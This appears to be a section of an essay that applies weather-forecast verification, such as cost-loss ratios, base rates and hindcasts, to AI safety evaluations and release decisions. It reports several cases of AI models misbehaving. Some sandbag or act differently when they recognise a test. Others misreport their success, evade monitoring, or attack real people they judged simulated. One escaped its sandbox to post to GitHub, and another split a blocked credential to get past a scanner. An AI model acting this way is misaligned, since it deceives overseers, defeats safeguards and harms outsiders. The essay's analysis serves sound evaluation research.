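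An overall score can hide a forecast's value to particular users. Richardson notes that the Brier skill score equals the total value to a group of users whose cost-loss ratios (C/L) are spread evenly from 0 to 1. For rain above 20 mm a day, with a base rate of 2%, the ensemble's Brier skill score was only 0.06, but its relative value reached about 0.6 for users with a low C/L. The best forecast can also differ between users. *Seamless prediction of high-impact weather events*, a 2023 comparison of rain forecasts, found that at one and three days ahead, one method was more valuable to users whose C/L was near the base rate, while another was more valuable to users whose protection cost nearly as much as the loss.

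Published values are often higher than users can expect. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), which describes an AI system for predicting extreme rain, tries many probability thresholds for each C/L and reports the highest value. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) does the same, but cautions that the result is a potential value, not what a user would have gained with a threshold fixed beforehand. CAWCR's *Cost/loss model and the relative value* explains that users have to choose a threshold from past forecasts, and that it may work less well on new ones.

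### Releasing or restricting an AI system

For an AI system, protection could mean delaying the release, limiting who gets access or adding safeguards. Take the careful evaluator from the earlier example of 1,000 releases, who gave 100 of them an 8% chance of a serious incident and the other 900 a 0.2% chance. Eight of the ten incidents came from the first group. If each incident costs 100 units and restricting a release would prevent it, the total expenses are:

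| C/L | Restrict none | Restrict all | Restrict the 100 riskier ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,200 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 100 | 210 |

The three decision-makers have the same information, but each should act differently. A pass mark that separated the 100 riskier releases from the rest would suit only the one with a C/L of 1%. For that decision-maker, the evaluator's relative value is 0.71, even though the evaluator's Brier score was barely better than the score from always forecasting the base rate.

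A company and the public can have different ratios. Suppose delaying a model's release would cost the company $50 million and prevent an incident that does $2 billion of damage, of which the company would pay $400 million. The company's C/L is 12.5%, but the public's is 2.5% because it counts everyone's losses. If the chance of an incident is 5%, the company saves money on average by releasing the model immediately, but the public would be better off if the company waited. The public's ratio would be higher if the delay also deprived customers of something useful.

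In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). A lower threshold for acting would explain the request, though officials may also have had different information about the risk.

Protection rarely prevents the whole loss, but Richardson shows that the model still works if the cost, C, is divided by only the part of the loss that protection would prevent. If the delay prevented only half of the $2 billion in damage, the public's threshold would double to 5%.

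Less burdensome precautions are also worth taking at lower probabilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards may mistake legitimate work for misuse. In ChatGPT, a user may be asked to review the flagged action, but if software connects directly to the model, its task will be stopped. A needless review might waste a minute and a needless stop might waste hours of work, so stopping a task should require stronger evidence than asking for a review.

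Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing a model needs. OpenAI had not been monitoring the unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because it had underestimated what the model could do. A forecast that is too low can lead a developer to leave out protection even when it would take little extra computing.

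### Thresholds in companies' safety frameworks

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published safety policies, including Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. A common element is the capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk and need new safeguards. This is different from a threshold for p, so a company still has to decide how sure it must be that a model has the ability, and how likely harm must be, before it adds those safeguards.

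OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a minimum size for the loss by defining severe harm to include a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI also estimates the probability of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but its rule for accepting a risk refers to "acceptable levels" without giving a number. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company is now rewriting, similarly requires it to have "sufficiently minimized" the risks before deploying a highly capable model. The $1 billion figure still puts an upper limit on C/L for a given safeguard. If a $20 million safeguard would prevent such a loss, it is worth using whenever the probability is above 2%, and at lower probabilities if the loss is larger.

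OpenAI's framework accepts some false alarms. The company has treated models as crossing a capability threshold when it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence that they had. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability in its Astra model. It slowed the model's development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by 1 September, more tests had convinced the company that Astra did meet the threshold. The early warning was correct, but one case can't show how often such warnings are wrong.

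Anthropic dropped its prespecified tests in October 2024 because they might miss new risks or "be overly conservative", which correspond to the misses and false alarms in a contingency table. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires Anthropic to explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks. This resembles weighing C against pL, but the policy doesn't require figures for either, so outsiders would struggle to check that Anthropic applies the same threshold to every model.

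One of Anthropic's decisions does fit the cost-loss model well. In February, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automated research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Writing a report costs far less than delaying a model, so even a fairly small chance that the judgment was wrong is enough to justify writing one.

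Pausing is much more expensive. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. The current policy makes no such unconditional promise, on the grounds that less careful developers might carry on. In the cost-loss model, a pause that prevents little of the harm is justified only if the harm is very likely. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises that many people had relied on. A company that can revise its threshold after seeing the test results may also be tempted to choose one that its model passes.

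False alarms about whole models are hard to count because nobody can observe what harm an unreleased model would have done. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to a statement from its head of safety systems quoted in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). A council that grits a road, by contrast, can still check whether the temperature fell below freezing.

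### When nobody agrees on the loss

The cost-loss model needs a value for the loss, L, and people don't agree on one for the worst outcomes, such as an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of control over AI. They don't agree on the probability either, and there is no record of past cases to calibrate it against. Treating the loss as infinite doesn't help, because C/L is then zero and the user should protect against any risk at all, unless a forecast puts the probability at exactly zero.

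When the probability and size of a loss are hard to estimate, one option is to work with ranges. Suppose monitoring adds $20 million to the cost of training a model, and the chance that it prevents a serious breach is between 0.1% and 5%. Monitoring is worthwhile if the loss from a breach exceeds the cost of monitoring divided by that probability (C/p), which is $20 billion at the lower probability and $400 million at the higher one. Someone who estimates the loss at $50 billion and someone who estimates it at $5 trillion can therefore both support monitoring. Ranges are less useful for an expensive step such as a year-long pause, because some plausible ratios of cost to loss (C/L) may be above the estimated probability and others below it.

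Richardson also describes a way to avoid pricing the loss. The evaluator can ask decision-makers to choose between paying for protection and accepting a stated chance of the worst outcome, then vary that chance until they have no preference. The chance at that point is their threshold. People who especially dislike large losses will have a threshold below C/L, which seems reasonable for a catastrophe, because nobody can average the loss over many repetitions. With this method, people no longer have to agree on L, but they will still differ on how much risk is acceptable.

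A second reply is precaution, as when OpenAI acts on a danger it can't rule out. This makes most sense for steps that sacrifice little and are easy to reverse. If evaluators can no longer rule out the danger for any leading model, the rule becomes "always protect" and their tests stop affecting the decision. Restrictions can also cause harm. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* points out that the abilities that help criminals break into systems also help defenders find and fix flaws, so withholding a model could leave some systems less secure.

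The third reply is to let a public authority set the threshold. The authority could count losses to people outside the company and apply the same rule to competitors, so that a careful developer doesn't lose business to a careless one. Anthropic and OpenAI both support some version of this. Anthropic's policy favours having third parties decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate, with similar standards across countries. OpenAI wants governments to set safety requirements and strengthen the public institutions that test models before release.

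An authority could not measure the loss from an unprecedented catastrophe any better, so its threshold would still be a judgement about how much risk to accept. For the most severe harms this is probably the best of the three replies, because the people exposed to the risk would have some say in that judgement. But the authority would need to publish its threshold before seeing a model's results. It would also need to be held accountable for both needless restrictions and disasters, to avoid the forecaster's dilemma.

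## Which weather methods fail for AI systems, and why?

Weather forecasts are easier to verify than AI systems, partly because the atmosphere behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing a forecast. Its averages change slowly, it produces a new outcome every day regardless of the forecast, and people agree on what a degree is. AI systems differ on all these points, but some of the differences cause more problems for evaluation than others.

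Changing base rates and a shortage of releases make results less certain, but most methods remain usable. If a model recognises that it is being tested, a good test result can wrongly predict how it will behave after release, though evaluators can still discover the error then. If a bad result stops the release, evaluators can't check whether the forecast was wrong. Disagreement over what counts as dangerous is the most serious problem, because then no observation can show whether the forecast was right.

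### Base rates that keep changing

Climatology is a useful baseline only if past frequencies are a good guide to future ones. OpenAI's measurements show little sign of a stable average for chatbots. Over four successive models, the rate of harassment per 100,000 replies was 32.0, 70.4, 56.0 and 63.4. Four values are too few to tell whether the rate is rising or just fluctuating. Williams and colleagues list several things that can change how people use a model, including new applications, world events, new third-party tools and the time of year.

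The climate is changing too, so seasonal forecasters have had to allow for trends. Mason explains in *Seasonal and longer-range forecasts* that two series with a trend will usually be correlated, so a forecaster can get credit for skill without being able to predict how one year will differ from the next. An evaluator who predicts that every new model will be better at coding than the last could get undeserved credit in the same way. Mason suggests scoring the trend and the year-to-year changes separately, or using a shorter and more recent reference period.

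The best length for that period depends on how fast things are changing. Suppose a quantity drifts by b per period and also varies randomly around its trend with variance σ². The average of the last N values lags behind the next one by b(N + 1)/2, so its mean squared error as a forecast is

σ²(1 + 1/N) + [b(N + 1)/2]².

A longer record shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. These are the errors for a slow drift and a fast one, in units of σ²:

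| Drift per period | Last value | Last 2 | Last 5 | Last 10 | Last 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03σ | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.21 | 1.13 | 1.25 |
| 0.5σ | 2.25 | 2.06 | 3.45 | 8.66 | 61.1 |

A ten-year average is slightly better than a 30-year one when the drift is slow, but when the drift is fast, the forecaster should average only the last two values. If misbehaviour rates change from one model to the next as quickly as in the fast drift, evaluators lose little by using the previous model's rate as their baseline.

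Weather verification methods that rely on past records are less useful for AI systems when the event is rare, because estimating its frequency takes a long record and most of that record would come from outdated models. Sudden changes are also harder to handle than gradual ones. If a developer gave a chatbot access to people's email, the chatbot's record might become useless overnight, which won't happen to a city's rainfall records.

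### Few releases

OpenAI's study covered four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Each produced enough conversations to check a predicted rate fairly precisely, but one release can't show whether the forecasting method will work on the next.

Suppose a method truly beats its baseline in 70% of releases. An evaluator would need about 37 releases to have an 80% chance of showing, at the 5% significance level, that the method beats the baseline more than half the time. At the pace of releases in OpenAI's study, collecting that many would take about six years.

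Scoring 20 kinds of misbehaviour for each release helps less than it seems to, because all 20 scores can be wrong for the same reason, as forecasts for neighbouring places can.

Seasonal forecasters have worked with small samples for decades. Mason gives the example of a computer model's forecasts of January–March rainfall at Kalbarri, Western Australia, from 1971 to 2000. The correlation with the observed rainfall was 0.39, with a 90% range from 0.08 to 0.64. Without the three wettest years, the correlation was only 0.08.

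To get larger samples, forecasters make hindcasts, which are forecasts of past years made with a current model. OpenAI did something similar when it simulated its earlier releases in hindsight. Mason warns that hindcasts usually exaggerate skill, because the people who build the model have already seen the years it will predict. It is safer to build the model on only the earlier years and then predict the later ones. Even then, forecasters may choose predictors they already know worked over the whole period. OpenAI's hindsight forecasts had a comparable advantage, because the list of misbehaviours for GPT-5.1 included calculator hacking, which first appeared with that model.

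AI developers can reconstruct the starting point of a hindcast better than climate scientists can. Forecasts for the next decade depend on conditions below the ocean's surface, which were rarely measured before the 1990s, so scientists can't properly start hindcasts from before then. A developer that has kept its old models and conversations can recreate much of what it knew before an earlier release.

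Mason thinks even five or ten years of such forecasts are worth scoring if the forecasters report the wide uncertainty. When there are too few cases at one timescale, they can also look at shorter timescales, though a model that predicts seasons well may not predict decades well. Similarly, AI evaluators could test a method for predicting rare disasters on common failures. A method that can't predict how often a model invents facts deserves little trust on disasters, but success with invented facts would be only weak evidence that it can predict them.

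Some researchers also leave out awkward cases. A major volcanic eruption can cool the climate and ruin a ten-year forecast, so some choose starting dates that avoid eruptions. Mason accepts this for studying a model but notes that it gives a biased estimate of how well real forecasts will do. An evaluator who excluded every release that came with a surprising new tool would introduce the same bias.

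### A system that can recognise a test

Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked it which came from tests. It labelled 98.9–100% of the transcripts from each traditional evaluation as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Its main clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

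The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 in 2026. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended.

The two figures measure different things. GPT-5.2 was answering a direct question about a complete transcript. When it did the tasks itself, its reasoning mentioned an alignment test much less often, in 1.2% of runs in one group of alignment tests and 26.8% in another. In real conversations, the rate was 0.018%.

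Neither figure shows whether recognising a test changes what a model does. Suppose a model would misbehave in 100 of every 100,000 conversations, but never does so when it suspects a test. If it recognises 98.9% of tests and wrongly suspects 5.38% of real conversations, it will misbehave at these rates:

in tests: 100 × 0.011 = 1.1 per 100,000

in real use: 100 × 0.946 = 94.6 per 100,000.

The test would understate the real rate of misbehaviour by a factor of 86. A model that recognised tests equally well but did not change its behaviour in response would misbehave at a rate of 100 both in tests and in real use.

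Some experiments suggest that recognizing a test makes models behave better. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes one in which Anthropic suppressed features inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, including some associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned less often that it was being tested, and it misbehaved more.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a simpler experiment with a honeypot, a test that tempts a model to cheat. Adding one sentence to tell the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. This evidence is tentative because the work took only a couple of days and tried one change of wording.

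By contrast, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, and all six did worse in tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose made a large difference, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects. The models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly had the largest gaps between tests and real use. For example, a model that thinks evaluators are testing its persistence might ignore a warning that it would otherwise respect.

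These findings are compatible with the honeypot result, because the sentence added to Fable 5.2's input described what the benchmark measured as well as identifying it as a benchmark.

Recognising a test can also distort the measurement of a model's ability. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a test of how well models find obscure information on the web. In some cases, Opus 4.6 recognised the test and decrypted the answers, which would make it look better at searching than it was. A model may also do badly on purpose. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI, describes a test in which o3 learned that a high score would prevent its release. The released version of o3 deliberately underperformed in 10.8% of samples.

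Evaluators can't correct for this by multiplying test results by a fixed number, because the error can go in either direction. In Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, an AI judge found that recognising a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

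Models can also mistake reality for a test. In July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the hacking exercise AISI had set it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model thought nothing was real. That seems right, since a model that excuses an attack this way in a test could do the same outside one.

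The best response to evaluation awareness is to rely more on real use. When Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations, the rates of three signs of awareness were all within a factor of 2.6 of those in real traffic. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used no tests and instead examined 8,600 real coding sessions. Agents seriously misrepresented their success about 2% of the time and seriously evaded monitoring about as often.

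Verification after release therefore still works for common failures, but it is much weaker for dangerous situations that seldom arise in ordinary use. Evaluators have to invent those, and a model may more easily recognise an invented situation as a test. A model could also behave well in real use only when it infers that it is being monitored. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed reasoning about grading or oversight in only about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT replies, but they warn that models might learn to reason this way without writing it down.

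### Predictions that prevent their own test

When a developer holds back a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, nobody can check a forecast of how the model would have behaved with the public. Deployment simulation has the same limit, because researchers can verify its forecasts only after a release.

Weather warnings can cause a similar problem. A tornado warning may save lives, which would make a forecast of deaths very hard to score. If a forecaster predicts 50 deaths, and everyone takes shelter and nobody dies, the forecast may have been badly wrong or extremely useful. Forecasters can avoid this by predicting the storm instead and scoring that forecast.

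The earlier example of 1,000 releases shows how much evidence disappears when a company acts on its forecasts. Suppose it withholds the 100 releases with an 8% chance of a serious incident and goes ahead with the other 900:

| | Incident | No incident |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld (100) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Released (900) | 2 | 898 |

Nobody can tell which of the withheld models were hits and which were false alarms, so the evaluator could be useless or nearly perfect. If none of them would have caused an incident, the hit rate is 0 and the false alarm rate is 100/998, or 10%. If all of them would have, the hit rate is 100/102, or 98%, and the false alarm rate is 0.

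The company can still check the forecasts for the models it released. Two incidents in 900 releases is 0.22%, close to the predicted 0.2%. This check avoids the forecaster's dilemma, because the company chose the cases by their forecasts. But evaluators who fear being blamed for an incident have a reason to call every doubtful model too risky, because nobody can prove them wrong about a model that was withheld.

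The company could fill in the top row by releasing a few of the riskier models at random, but that would be reckless if the predicted harm were severe. It would be better to let a small group use the model under close monitoring and to predict what the model will attempt rather than the harm it will cause, much as forecasters predict storms rather than deaths. A monitor can stop an attempt before it does damage and still count it.

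OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited use of this kind. OpenAI gave some of its staff a model that could work alone for very long periods, and it behaved in ways that the company's tests had not captured. In one case, its instructions were to post results only to an internal chat, but it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, and then posted them on the public site GitHub. In another, after a scanner blocked a login credential, the model split the credential into two disguised pieces and later rejoined them.

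OpenAI paused access and turned these failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access.

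Limited use showed that the tests had missed something, which nobody would have learned from a cancelled release. But it doesn't fully replace the missing outcomes. A company's staff use a model differently from the public, and a developer that finds a fault will repair it, so nobody learns how the original version would have behaved in wide use. OpenAI reported no serious evasion of its safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access, but it didn't give the number of sessions, so readers can't calculate an upper bound on the rate. A small trial can also cause harm. OpenAI quickly withdrew the GitHub post, but several people had already seen it and used the model's method in their own work.

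### No unit for danger

Weather forecasts can be ambiguous too. Mason points out that it isn't always clear whether a seasonal forecast is for the average over a region or for every place in it, and the score can depend on which the evaluator assumes. The forecaster can fix this by adding a few words. A forecast that a model will have a "dangerous capability" is harder to fix, because people disagree about what the phrase should mean.

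Wallach and colleagues compare this with how social scientists measure contested ideas such as democracy and ideology. They recommend settling what a concept means before deciding how to measure it. To measure how much text demeans social groups, for example, researchers first choose the groups and define what counts as demeaning, perhaps as comparing a group to animals, objects or a disease. They then decide who will label the text and how to add up the results. More careful counting won't resolve an objection that the definition leaves out common slurs.

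Suppose an evaluator forecasts 15 demeaning replies per 1,000. Reviewers later find 12 under the original definition and 20 when they also count slurs. The forecast was too high by one definition and too low by the other, and more data would not settle which definition is right.

The disagreement is more serious for cyberattacks. One evaluator might call a model dangerous if it can find an unknown flaw in widely used software, and another only if it can carry out a whole attack without help. A third might care most about how much it helps a beginner. A model could be dangerous by the first definition but not by the other two. Even after a real attack, the evaluators could disagree about whether it was the kind of event they had meant.

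Wallach and colleagues list seven ways to check a measurement, and predicting later events is only one of them. Another, discriminant validity, is about whether a test accidentally measures something else. On the honeypot benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Opus 5.5, so it looked much more honest. But after looking more closely, peralice thought that Fable 5.2 lied, exaggerated and exploited weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5. The benchmark may have been measuring how well a model spots a trap. If so, an evaluator could predict the benchmark scores perfectly and still mislead a customer who wanted an honest model.

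The best reply is to replace the contested phrase with an observable event. An evaluator might predict that a model will break into a copy of a particular company network, without help and within eight hours, in at least three of ten attempts. Baselines, proper scores and calibration all work for predictions like this one, but they can't show whether a model that succeeded would be too dangerous to release.

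Wallach and colleagues argue that settling the definition separately would let more people help decide it, including policymakers, users and anyone the system might harm, because they wouldn't need to understand the software. Evaluators would also have to recheck the definition and the test for each new purpose. A break-in test that is adequate for a chatbot with no tools may be a poor guide to an agent that already has a company's passwords.
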